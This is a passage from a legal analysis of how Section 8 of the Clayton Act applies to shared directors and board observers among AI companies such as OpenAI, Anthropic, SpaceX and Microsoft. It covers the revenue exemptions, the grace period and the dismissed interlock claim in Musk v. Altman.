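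Elon Musk's position also suggests that SpaceX controls xAI. SpaceX's *DRS/A*, a draft of its registration statement, lists him as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a later version, states that his votes let him control the election of the whole board. These filings show that Musk controls SpaceX, while the legal test is whether SpaceX controls xAI. But Musk founded xAI and ran it before the sale, so SpaceX would have little chance of showing that its subsidiary makes its own decisions about competition.

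The purchase also changed how Section 8 applies to SpaceX's directors. Before February 2026, a person could have joined the boards of both SpaceX and an AI developer without much concern, because rockets do not compete with chatbots. If both seats were lawful when that person took them, the one-year grace period would run until about February 2027.

### Competition outside AI models

A shared director is a problem even if the two companies compete in only one line of business. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet all rent out computing power, so the ban would cover each pair even if none of them had ever trained a model. SpaceX has begun to compete with them in that business, and Axios reports that it wants more contracts like the one with Anthropic. SpaceX also sells satellite internet access through Starlink, and Amazon has been building a rival network. Its social network X competes with Meta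 for users and advertisers.

Nvidia also has overlaps of this kind. Google and Amazon design AI chips and rent them to developers, including Anthropic, that could otherwise spend the money on Nvidia's chips. A director shared by Nvidia and Alphabet would therefore raise a question about competition in chips, whether or not Nvidia's Nemotron models compete with Google's. Nvidia's links with Meta and SpaceX are closer to an ordinary supply relationship.

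Official industry codes would miss much of this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its code as 7372, prepackaged software, which is also Microsoft's code. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of shares, lists Amazon as a mail-order retailer and Nvidia as a semiconductor maker. A search within each code would therefore find any director shared by Anthropic and Microsoft but miss any shared by Anthropic and Amazon.

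### The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic has seven directors. It named all of them when it announced Vas Narasimhan's appointment, and a profile by the reporter Stephanie Palazzolo, last updated on 18 May 2026, lists the same people. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the board still had seven seats on 21 October.

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and one for OpenAI Group, the company under the Foundation that sells the products. The technology news site The Information lists eight directors without separating the two boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, were appointed to both boards in July 2026.

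| Company | Director | Main position, present or past |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic and chair of its board |
| Anthropic | Yasmin Razavi | Spark Capital, a venture capital firm |
| Anthropic | Jay Kreps | Chief executive of Confluent, a data software company |
| Anthropic | Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix |
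| Anthropic | Chris Liddell | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft |
| Anthropic | Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company |
| OpenAI | Bret Taylor | Chair of both boards; co-founder of Sierra, an AI company |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site |
| OpenAI | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation |
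| OpenAI | Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony |
| OpenAI | Paul Nakasone | Former director of the National Security Agency |
| OpenAI | Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
| OpenAI | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm |
| OpenAI | David Vélez | Nubank, a digital bank |
| OpenAI | Robin Vince | BNY, a bank |

OpenAI and Anthropic have no directors in common. The OpenAI Foundation has also appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board, and he is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group. He is not an Anthropic director either. Section 8 does not prevent Taylor from chairing both of OpenAI's boards, because the Foundation and the company it controls are not competitors.

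The four trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do not sit on the company's board, but the trust can elect a majority of its directors. Kahn reports that on 21 October the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. None of them is on OpenAI's list of directors.

Several of these directors have past ties to other developers. When Anthropic announced Hastings's appointment, it mentioned his service on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. He left Microsoft's board in 2012 and Facebook's in 2019, so neither seat overlaps with his current one. Liddell's former job at Microsoft does not overlap with his current seat either. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's in March 2023.

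Eight companies make 28 possible pairs, and these lists are enough to check only one, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruling out every individual interlock would also require comparing the current directors of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX with each other and with the names above. For most pairs of those companies, a shared director would need a lawyer's immediate attention because the companies have so many businesses in common.

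### Links to smaller AI companies

Section 8 also covers companies that are not frontier developers, and two of OpenAI's directors help run companies that sell AI products. Taylor's company, Sierra, sells businesses agents that answer their customers' questions, and OpenAI sells businesses the tools to build similar agents. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, a service whose subscribers can use chatbots from several developers, and OpenAI sells subscriptions to its own chatbot.

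Neither link is necessarily unlawful. Sierra and Quora can both argue that they are customers of the large developers, and Sierra can add that a finished customer-service agent does a different job from a general model. But a retailer that wants to automate its helpline could hire Sierra or build something with OpenAI's tools, and a court following the TRW decision would ask how often the two companies pursue the same customers. For Poe, it would ask whether people subscribe to it instead of ChatGPT. The revenue tests could still exempt either link. If they did not, Taylor and D'Angelo could not solve the problem by recusing themselves from certain votes.

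Musk's roles at SpaceX and Tesla are a less troubling example. He ran both companies when SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026. People often call Tesla an AI company because it develops self-driving cars and robots, but few customers would choose between a self-driving car and a subscription to SpaceX's Grok. Unless the two companies compete to sell something else, Section 8 allows him to hold both positions.

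## When is the overlap too small or too early to count?

Two companies can be obvious rivals and still lawfully share a director. Section 8 applies only if both are above a certain size, and it exempts them if one or both earn little from competing products. The best-known AI developers are easily large enough. The exemptions matter more than the size requirement because several companies that sell AI models earn most of their money from something else.

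### The size threshold

The ban applies only if each corporation has capital, surplus and undivided profits above a threshold. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) set it at $54,402,000 from 16 January, about 65 per cent higher than in 2017.

Section 8 does not define this accounting phrase, but state company law offers a guide. The Delaware Code (2024) defines surplus as a corporation's net assets (total assets minus total liabilities) beyond its capital. Capital and surplus together therefore roughly equal what the company owns minus what it owes, which can be far less than it has raised. A lab that sells $500 million of shares and spends $460 million of it on renting computers has $40 million left, which is below the threshold. If it bought the computers instead, they would count as assets and keep it above the threshold.

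Large losses can have the same effect. Anthropic's registration statement showed a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A loss that large could leave a very valuable company with little net worth on its books. But only net worth at the end of the last completed fiscal year counts, and Anthropic sold new shares to the public in November 2026, so the threshold is unlikely to exempt anyone on its board.

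### Three exemptions for small overlaps

Above that size, a shared director is still lawful if any one of these conditions holds:

- Either company's competitive sales are less than $5,440,200.
- Either company's competitive sales are less than 2 per cent of its own total sales.
- Both companies' competitive sales are less than 4 per cent of their own total sales.

The U.S. Code defines competitive sales as a company's gross revenue from everything it sells in competition with the other company. Profit is irrelevant, and revenue from several small overlaps is added together. Each company counts only its own sales, so the two figures can be very different.

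The FTC adjusts the dollar floor each January (in 2025 it was about $5.14 million). The percentages are fixed and have no dollar cap. For a company with revenue of $400 billion, 2 per cent is $8 billion, which is more than 1,500 times the dollar floor and more than Anthropic earned from all its products in 2025.

Holian and colleagues recount that the American Bar Association wanted Congress to exempt overlaps worth less than $25 million a year, or those in which the two companies together had less than 10 per cent of the market. To apply a market-share test, a court would have needed sales figures for the whole market. The percentages that Congress chose are easier to work out, but they measure how much the overlap matters to a company rather than to customers.

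### A worked example

Suppose an AI lab earns $30 billion a year, including $25 billion from products that compete with a conglomerate's. The conglomerate earns $400 billion, including $7 billion from products that compete with the lab's. Those products bring in 1.75 per cent of the conglomerate's revenue, so one person may sit on both boards.

If the conglomerate's competing sales are $9 billion, they make up 2.25 per cent of its total sales, and the shared director is illegal. The 4 per cent exemption does not apply, because both companies must be below 4 per cent and the lab is at 83 per cent. That exemption suits two diversified companies, such as a retailer and a carmaker that each earn 3 per cent of their revenue from rival AI assistants. It is little use to Amazon and Microsoft, because they would also have to count their sales from cloud computing and every other business in which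 they compete.

A market-share test would treat the $7 billion case very differently. If customers spent $60 billion a year on these products, the lab and the conglomerate would together have 53 per cent of the market, and few people would call that overlap trivial. A $7 billion business is worth protecting, and a shared director could protect it by holding back the lab. This weakens one possible defence of the 2 per cent rule, that a conglomerate's board has little reason to change its strategy for so small a business.

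The answer also depends on which board the person joins. The statute compares a corporation's competitive sales with its total sales. If the conglomerate runs its AI business through a subsidiary, nearly all of the subsidiary's sales compete with the lab's. So a lab director who could legally sit on the parent's board could be breaking the law by sitting on the subsidiary's.

The percentage can rise without growth in AI revenue. If the conglomerate spun off a business with $100 billion in revenue, the same $7 billion would become 2.33 per cent of its remaining revenue. The FTC warns companies to check for this after a spin-off.

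### Trying the tests on real companies

OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly cannot use any of the exemptions. According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue in 2025, its last completed fiscal year, was $4.585 billion, and 2 per cent of that is about $92 million. Its sales in competition with OpenAI are surely far higher, since the two companies sell the same kinds of product. OpenAI also earns most of its revenue from those products.

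One person could probably have sat lawfully on the boards of both Amazon and Anthropic in 2026, although the two companies sell rival models. This assumes that the director sits on the board of Amazon itself, which had revenue of more than $700 billion in 2025, making the 2 per cent limit at least $14 billion. Amazon was probably below that limit even if everything it earns from AI models and coding tools, including its resale of Claude, competes with Anthropic. Its Claude sales are unlikely to have been much more than Anthropic's entire revenue, so its other models and tools would have needed to bring in something like $9 billion to reach the limit, which seems unlikely for 2025.

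Alphabet is probably closer to the limit, which is about $8 billion based on its 2025 revenue of about $400 billion. Advertising, its largest business, does not count as competing sales because Anthropic sells no advertising, and the rent Anthropic pays for Google's computers does not count either. That leaves paid access to Gemini, AI subscriptions, coding tools and perhaps some of Google's office software. Alphabet did not report a separate total for these in its 2025 accounts, and the result may depend on how much of the office software counts.

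Supply contracts can widen the exemption, with the perverse result that the more one rival pays the other, the easier it becomes for them to share a director legally. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic's rent to SpaceX for computers would come to about $37 billion a year. It would add to SpaceX's total sales but not to its competitive sales, because Anthropic does not rent out computers. Two per cent of $37 billion is $740 million, so this contract alone would let SpaceX's Grok earn that much in competition with Anthropic before a shared director became illegal.

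The exemptions could also protect two of OpenAI's current directors. If OpenAI earns less than 2 per cent of its revenue from tools that compete with Sierra's customer-service agents, Bret Taylor may keep his positions at both companies however large Sierra grows. Adam D'Angelo probably can't make the same argument, because Quora's Poe competes with ChatGPT subscriptions, which are a large part of OpenAI's business. He would have a better chance of qualifying by showing that Poe's competing sales are below $5.44 million or below 2 per cent of Quora's revenue.

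Companies can get these sums wrong even with full access to their own books. In one investigation, senior executives said certain products did not compete with those of the interlocked company, but documents the FTC obtained showed they did. The agency advises companies to ask the front-line employees who follow rival products.

The 4 per cent exemption is especially hard to check because it requires figures from both companies, and competitors have good reason not to exchange detailed sales data. The FTC suggests that outside lawyers may have to share the information in confidence. It also warns that relying on the other company's figures will not necessarily excuse a violation.

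### Free models and bundled AI

A model that a company gives away has no sales. If half of OpenAI's customers switched to Nvidia's free Nemotron models, Nvidia would still earn nothing from the models themselves, and the dollar floor would exempt a shared director unless the companies competed in some other way. Miles and colleagues also say the present ban does not cover companies that have launched a free product but not yet made money from it. But if a company charges for running its free model or for technical support, that revenue may count.

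Meta can pay for its free assistant with advertising revenue, but Anthropic sells no advertisements, so that revenue does not come from competing with Anthropic. A person may put questions to both Meta AI and Claude on the same day without creating any competitive sales for Meta.

OpenAI competes with Meta for advertisers, but it began testing advertisements only in early 2026. If its fiscal year is the calendar year, its 2025 figures apply until the end of 2026, and they include no advertising revenue. That revenue will count from January 2027. Even then, a shared director would be lawful if advertising were the companies' only overlap and brought in less than 2 per cent of OpenAI's total revenue.

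Companies also put AI into products they were already selling. Google used to charge $12 a month for its standard business office suite and another $20 for a Gemini add-on. In January 2025 it included Gemini in the suite and raised the price to $14. Google's competitive sales are $14 a month per subscriber if the whole suite competes with an AI lab's products or, judging by the price increase, about $2 if only the AI does.

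Assuming, for illustration, 50 million subscribers, the two methods give $8.4 billion and $1.2 billion a year. For a company with revenue of $400 billion, that is 2.1 per cent or 0.3 per cent, so the choice of method could decide whether a shared director is legal. The statute counts revenue from "products and services sold", which favours including the whole suite if customers buy it as one product. Google could reply that most of the price pays for email and storage, which the lab does not sell. Section 8 has no rule for dividing the price of a bundle.

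### Rivalry for researchers, chips and discoveries

Competing for chips or researchers adds nothing to competitive sales, and competing to make discoveries may add nothing for years, until the research leads to a product.

Two companies may sell no competing products but be developing ones that could compete later, and a shared director might review both companies' research budgets and pilot projects. The exemption for competitive sales below $5.44 million seems to apply here, because a company with no competing products on sale has competitive sales of zero. Machiraju, Maw and Gao, who discuss this case in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle, also conclude that Section 8 cannot reach this kind of competition. But they argue that there is no way to tell whether an exemption applies, because comparing research spending with sales revenue makes no sense.

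This gap matters less when the companies also sell rival products. The ban already stops anyone from being a director of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so no one can see both companies' hiring plans and unpublished research by sitting on both boards. But it gives no such protection to companies that compete only in research. For example, one person could sit on the boards of a large AI developer with an unreleased drug-design project and a young company that works only on drug design.

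### Labs with little or no revenue

A company can be well above Section 8's size threshold and still have too few sales for the ban to apply. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion without selling anything. Unless it has spent nearly all of that money, it is far above the size threshold. But a director of OpenAI or Alphabet can join its board without violating Section 8 as long as the company had no sales in its last fiscal year.

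Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, is further along. In October 2025 it released Tinker, a service that lets programmers customize open-weight models. Some Tinker customers might otherwise have paid a larger developer for a similar result. Tinker was free at first, so its 2025 sales may well have been below the dollar floor. If the company uses the calendar year, a full year of Tinker sales will count from January 2027.

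The floor is low for a successful product. About 22,700 people paying $20 a month would exceed it in a year. Miles and colleagues describe it as a minimum of about $5.1 million in revenue (the 2025 figure), but only sales in competition with the other company count. A start-up could earn $50 million from consulting and $3 million from its model and remain exempt. The exemption would apply until competitive sales reached the floor, even if an enforcer proved that two labs would soon be rivals and a court were willing to treat future competitors as competitors.

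### Last year's sales and the year of grace

Sales grow quickly in this industry, but Section 8 uses figures from the last completed fiscal year. In December 2026, the relevant figure for Anthropic is still the $4.585 billion it earned in 2025, although it earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Fiscal years also end at different times. Microsoft's ends in June, so its latest annual figures include the first half of 2026, while Anthropic's do not.

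The lag changes little for Anthropic, because its 2025 sales were already far above the floor and nearly all of them came from products that compete with other developers' products. The lag matters more for a start-up near the floor, or for a large company whose AI sales are approaching 2 per cent of its revenue.

A director who becomes ineligible because of any change in the company's capital or affairs, "from whatever cause", has a one-year grace period starting from that change. Someone who takes a second seat after the exemption has ended does not get the grace period.

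Suppose a start-up and an established AI lab share a director who joined both boards in 2025, and both companies use the calendar year. The start-up then grows very fast:

| Year | Start-up's competitive sales | Sales that count | Shared director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 million | None, from 2024 | Exempt |
| 2026 | $100 million | $1 million, from 2025 | Exempt |
| 2027 | $1 billion | $100 million, from 2026 | In the year of grace |
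| 2028 | Not yet known | $1 billion, from 2027 | Illegal |

The start-up may pass the dollar floor in January 2026, yet the director can stay until the end of 2027. By then she has spent nearly two years on the boards of companies with a substantial overlap. Holian and colleagues defend the grace year as helping to make a strict rule workable, since an interlock can quickly become illegal and companies need time to respond. A year is reasonable for replacing a director, but adding it to the fiscal-year lag is a problem in an industry where a company can earn seven times as much in nine months as in the whole previous year.

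The end date in this example assumes that the director loses her eligibility when the fiscal year closes, which is the natural reading because the sales that count do not change before then. But many boards hold elections every year. If shareholders re-elect the director in June 2027, an enforcer could argue that she was no longer eligible on that day, so the new term is not protected. Her lawyers would answer that the statute preserves her eligibility for the full year.

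If SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 ended a director's eligibility to serve both SpaceX and Anthropic, the grace year runs until February 2027. But SpaceX did not own xAI in 2025, so its sales that year included no chatbot subscriptions. The director could argue that the exemption lasts until the end of 2026, and the grace year until the end of 2027. A court might count xAI's 2025 revenue as SpaceX's, which could move the deadline back to February 2027, so a cautious director would leave one of the boards by then.

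## Do board observers count, and what did the Microsoft and OpenAI dispute settle?

A board observer may attend a company's board meetings and read its board papers, but may not vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI for about seven months, and before that one of Microsoft's directors had spent years on OpenAI's board. Elon Musk's company xAI later sued over both. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the Section 8 claim because both had left OpenAI before xAI brought the claim. She did not decide whether an observer counts as a director, so that question is still open.

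### Hoffman and Templeton

Reid Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and joined Microsoft's board in 2017, soon after Microsoft bought his company. He also sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023. Some court papers give his start date there as March 2017 and others as March 2018, but either way he held both seats for at least five years. He left OpenAI to avoid conflicts with his own AI start-up, Inflection, according to *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025).

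In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted a more stable board, and on 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Microsoft chose Deannah Templeton, a vice-president in its research division. Musk's lawyers date her service from about the day of the announcement, but the press did not report her name until January 2024, so she may have started later.

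Templeton's role ended on 9 July 2024. Microsoft told OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were already examining the partnership, and many press reports linked her departure to that scrutiny.

Apple almost had a similar seat. It had agreed in June 2024 to build ChatGPT into its devices, and reports in early July named Phil Schiller, who ran its App Store, as its future observer. After Microsoft withdrew, later reports indicated that Apple would not take the seat. OpenAI planned to hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead. Such meetings do not entitle anyone to see board papers, but a partner can still learn OpenAI's plans through them, and Section 8 does not regulate them.

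### The claim in Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, mainly over its change from a non-profit into a business. He added the Section 8 claim on 14 November, along with xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton as defendants. Two weeks later, the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds defendants until the trial. They wanted the judge to forbid any new interlock between Microsoft and OpenAI, and to stop the companies benefiting from confidential information obtained through the old ones.

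Hoffman's two seats were an ordinary individual interlock. The claim about Templeton was more complicated because she was not a voting director of either company. In their *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Musk and xAI call her a non-voting member of OpenAI's board and an agent of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. They add that Scott was an agent of Nadella, who was an officer and director of Microsoft. They admit that OpenAI's bylaws do not mention non-voting members, but say the bylaws do not prohibit them. They also point out that OpenAI often had nine directors when its published bylaws allowed seven.

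For both people, the complaint relies on competition between Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also includes a deputization claim involving Hoffman's venture capital firm, Greylock.

OpenAI answered that there was no live dispute because neither Hoffman nor Templeton still had any connection with its board. The DOJ and FTC were not parties, but federal law lets the government explain its legal views to a court in other people's cases. They did so on 10 January 2025, ten days before President Biden left office. Their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) took no position on the facts or on whether the judge should grant the injunction. It urged her not to hold that a resignation is enough to end a Section 8 case, or that someone can avoid the ban by attending board meetings as an observer.

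### Does a resignation end the case?

The agencies based the first point mainly on *United States v. W.T. Grant Co.*, a 1953 Supreme Court decision. John Hancock, a banker, sat on the boards of three pairs of retailers that the government considered competitors, including the variety-store chains W.T. Grant and S.H. Kress. Soon after the government sued, he resigned from one board in each pair and promised not to return. The Court held that his resignations did not make the case moot, so judges could still decide it. Otherwise, a defendant could resign, have the case dismissed and then go back to the same boards.

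The government still lost. The trial judge had refused an injunction because he found no real danger that Hancock would break the law again, and the Supreme Court declined to overturn that decision. So even if a Section 8 suit continues after a director resigns, the government may not get an injunction.

The TRW case gave the agencies a more helpful precedent. Horace Shepard had resigned from Addressograph's board and sworn to avoid unlawful board seats in future. The Ninth Circuit still refused to treat the case as moot, because it was concerned about any future violation of Section 8, not only Shepard's return to Addressograph.

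The agencies also argued that an interlock can do harm after it ends. If a director tells her own company when a rival plans to release its next model, the company still has that information after she resigns. In their view, a case can continue if the plaintiff properly alleges either that the violation is likely to recur or that the companies still hold sensitive information from it. Retained information matters for AI developers because a decision about what kind of model to train can stay commercially important for a year or more.

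Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled against xAI on 4 March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) relies on the difference between standing and mootness. A plaintiff has standing to seek an injunction if, when the suit begins, it is suffering an injury or faces an imminent one that the court could prevent. A case becomes moot if it begins properly but later events leave the court with nothing to decide.

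The rule in *W.T. Grant* applies only to mootness. Hancock resigned after the government had sued him, but Templeton had left OpenAI four months before xAI brought its Section 8 claim, and Hoffman twenty months before. xAI therefore had no current injury from an interlock when it sued, and the judge wrote that there was "no claim to moot."

Gonzalez Rogers relied on *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision. The government had argued that courts should presume a danger of future violations even when the defendant stopped before anyone sued. The Supreme Court called this an "immense and unacceptable stretch" because it would let plaintiffs sue without showing an injury of their own. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that the TRW decision supported the opposite conclusion, since the FTC had issued its complaint after Shepard resigned. But she thought she could not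 follow it without contradicting the later Supreme Court cases.

xAI could still have obtained standing by showing that a new interlock was imminent. It offered news articles and interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board, and it argued that there had been a resignation only because regulators were suspicious. The judge found no concrete evidence of that suspicion, and she did not think Hoffman's regrets made his return likely. She refused the injunction and also dismissed the whole Section 8 claim.

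The judge's reasoning is convincing on the injunction, because an injunction only controls future conduct. It is less complete on the rest of the claim. xAI had also asked for treble damages (three times a plaintiff's loss), and a company can recover damages for a past injury that will not recur. When she dismissed the claim, the judge did not discuss damages or the agencies' argument about retained information, although xAI's proposed injunction had covered that information.

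xAI would have struggled to use either gap. Musk started the company in March 2023, the same month that Hoffman left OpenAI's board, so Hoffman's two seats can hardly have cost it any business. For Templeton's seven months, xAI would have had to show that it lost money because of the interlock.

There is also an easier way to reconcile the ruling with the TRW case, which the judge did not mention. The FTC brought that case before its own administrative tribunal, where the constitutional rules on standing do not apply. On that view, the ruling limits private plaintiffs and leaves the FTC free to pursue an interlock that has already ended. The DOJ has to sue in court, but it does not need to have lost business to enforce the law. As in 1953, its main difficulty after a resignation is persuading a judge that an injunction is still worth granting.

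Under this decision, a private company has to sue before the observer leaves. xAI would have had to sue over Templeton before 9 July 2024, and even Musk's original complaint, which did not mention Section 8, came almost a month too late. Companies do not always announce their observers, so a competitor may not learn of one in time. A company that expects a lawsuit can also withdraw its observer first. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, but they must follow the Supreme Court cases this one relies on.

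### The case after March 2025

Gonzalez Rogers divided the rest of the lawsuit into phases. She gave the claims about OpenAI's charitable purpose an early trial and put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely, according to Atkins (2025), in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*. On 1 May 2025 she ruled on which of the early claims could proceed, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025). The order did not revisit Section 8.

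Three weeks later the plaintiffs filed their second amended complaint, which repeats the Section 8 claim the judge had dismissed. They explained in a footnote that they had removed claims she dismissed without permission to amend. Her March order did not say whether xAI could amend the Section 8 claim, so its lawyers may have thought they could try again. Repeating the claim does not revive it unless the judge agrees.

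The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict as her own (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original non-profit structure (Fortune, 2026), and they had no antitrust claims to consider.

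After the verdict, according to the Miami Herald (2026), the judge told the lawyers it was not clear to her that the remaining antitrust claims "are actually good claims", because the industry has "lots of competition". Such competition is a serious problem for xAI's allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft had created a monopoly. It would be no defence to a Section 8 claim, which requires the two companies to compete with each other, so every witness who described them as fierce rivals would have helped a plaintiff to prove an interlock.

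Swift (2026) reports in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that by 26 May, Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims. Neither the May 2025 order nor the verdict changed the dismissal of the Section 8 claim.

### Can an observer be a "director"?

The DOJ and FTC argued broadly that an individual "cannot evade liability" by serving as an observer on a competitor's board. A few lines later, they argued more narrowly that an observer "may be" a director "in certain circumstances", so the judge should look at the facts. Their example is a person whom Section 8 bars from a board meeting and who asks someone else to attend as an observer.

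The agencies supported this with cases in which courts refused to let companies avoid Section 8 through a technicality. In *Square D Co. v. Schneider S.A.* (1991), a New York trial court wrote that a company cannot escape the ban by calling its agents on a competitor's board "something other than either officers or directors". That description fits observers well, but the agencies cited no decision that held an observer to be a director.

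The practical case for including observers is strong. Congress wanted to remove the opportunity for rivals to coordinate, and an observer can pass on a rival's plans without having a vote. She usually receives the same papers as the directors and hears the same discussions, so she can learn about prices, release dates and spending on computers. She can normally speak, too, and many boards settle most questions by discussion and seldom hold a close vote. A respected observer from the company's largest investor may therefore have more influence than some directors.

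Gonzalez Rogers seemed to agree when she heard arguments in February 2025. Ortutay and O'Brien report that she asked why Templeton was there, if not to tell Microsoft what she heard, and concluded that Templeton "actually should not be there". Judges often test arguments this way at a hearing, and Gonzalez Rogers did not repeat the remark in her ruling. One innocent answer to her question is that Microsoft had billions of dollars in a company whose board had just dismissed and rehired its chief executive, and any large investor would want some warning before that happened again. But if an observer counts as a director, innocent motives are no defence under Section 8.

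The main argument against counting observers is the text of Section 8, which says "director or officer". An observer is ordinarily neither. When Congress extended the ban in 1990, it added only certain officers, not everyone else who might know a company's secrets.

An observer's lack of a vote is good but not conclusive evidence that the observer is not a director. Delaware, where OpenAI's companies are registered, allows a corporation to give some directors less voting power than others. The bigger legal difference is that directors owe the company a fiduciary duty to put its interests ahead of their own and those of whoever appointed them. Observers usually owe no such duty. Their rights come from a contract, which may also require them to keep information confidential and allow the board to exclude them from sensitive discussions.

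That difference removes one of the two harms behind Section 8 but may worsen the other. An observer does not have divided loyalties, because everyone knows that she works for the company that sent her. For the same reason, she may pose a greater danger of using the other company's secrets to help her employer. A shared director who uses one company's secrets to help the other breaches a duty to the first, whereas an observer may be restrained only by a confidentiality agreement.

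A securities case further supports the textual argument. In *Obasi Investment Ltd. v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2019), investors sued two non-voting observers under a law that makes directors, and people "performing similar functions", liable for false statements in a share offering. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the observers did not perform similar functions because they could not vote, were loyal to the firm that had placed them there, and could not be voted out by shareholders. Section 8 has no phrase about similar functions, so an observer has an even better argument that it does not apply to her. But the securities law determines who must pay investors for a misleading document, and there is less reason to impose that liability on someone who merely listens, while listening is a large part of what worries antitrust enforcers.

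A court that follows the statute's wording closely would probably hold that an ordinary observer is not a director. The agencies' narrower argument is more likely to succeed. An executive of one AI developer might resign as a director of another and return the next month as an observer. If she still received the same papers and spoke in the same debates, and the directors still followed her advice, a judge could reasonably conclude that only her title had changed. Templeton's case was a weaker test of this argument because she had never been a director of OpenAI.

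Even in its narrower version, the agencies' test for observers would make Section 8, which they describe as a "clear ban", less clear. A great advantage of Section 8 is that a lawyer can often find an interlock by comparing two lists of names. If an observer's status depends on how she behaves, a court needs minutes, emails and testimony about what happened in the boardroom.

The antitrust agencies have often dealt with observers through negotiation. In December 2024 the Chinese technology company Tencent, under scrutiny from the DOJ, removed two directors from the board of the game developer Epic Games. It also gave up its right to appoint directors or observers there on its own. A company that agrees to such terms avoids a lawsuit, so no court decides whether the law required them.

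### Templeton's job and Microsoft's sales

Even if observers count as directors, xAI would have had to overcome two other obstacles that the judge never reached.

Section 8 requires a qualifying position at both companies, and it was also doubtful that Templeton's position at Microsoft qualified. She helped run a division of nearly 1,500 scientists and engineers, but the complaint does not allege that Microsoft's board elected or chose her, so she may not have been an officer under the statute. This is why Musk's lawyers described her as an agent of Scott and, through him, of Nadella.

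The agencies offered a simpler theory, that a company itself violates Section 8 if it places its agent on a competitor's board. They relied on the ruling against TRW itself, but in that case Shepard was personally a director of both companies. To apply the theory to Templeton, a court would have to accept both that an observer can count as a director and that an employee's seat can belong to her employer.

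The other obstacle is the exemption for a company whose competitive sales are below 2 per cent of its total sales. The complaint asserts that Microsoft was above this limit, but gives no figures. Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2022 was about $198 billion, so the limit during Hoffman's last months at OpenAI was nearly $4 billion. Microsoft's sales in competition with OpenAI can't have been anywhere near that. It began selling GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model, only in June 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and began to charge for a version of it in February 2023. Microsoft announced Copilot for its office software in mid-March 2023, when Hoffman's departure was already public.

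For almost all of Templeton's time as an observer, the relevant figures came from the year to June 2023, when Microsoft's revenue was about $212 billion and the limit was about $4.2 billion. Microsoft did not begin selling Copilot for office software generally until November 2023. It was already selling access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, but that business was new. The two together are very unlikely to have brought in $4.2 billion that year.

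xAI's best reply would have been to count Microsoft's revenue from search and news advertising, which was about $12 billion a year. Microsoft's 2024 annual report did name OpenAI as a competitor in that business. But OpenAI had no advertisements to sell at the time, so an advertiser in 2023 could not have chosen ChatGPT over Microsoft's search engine, Bing. ChatGPT may have taken some of Bing's users, but competition for users alone creates no competitive sales.

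Section 8 therefore probably did not forbid either link, even if observers count as directors. Microsoft would have more trouble relying on the exemption today, because it earns much more from Copilot and from selling access to AI models.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

For interlocks outside Section 8, the DOJ and FTC pointed to Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair competition that the FTC had mentioned in its 2017 guidance. Section 5 does not mention directors, so the FTC could use it against an observer without showing that the observer was a director.

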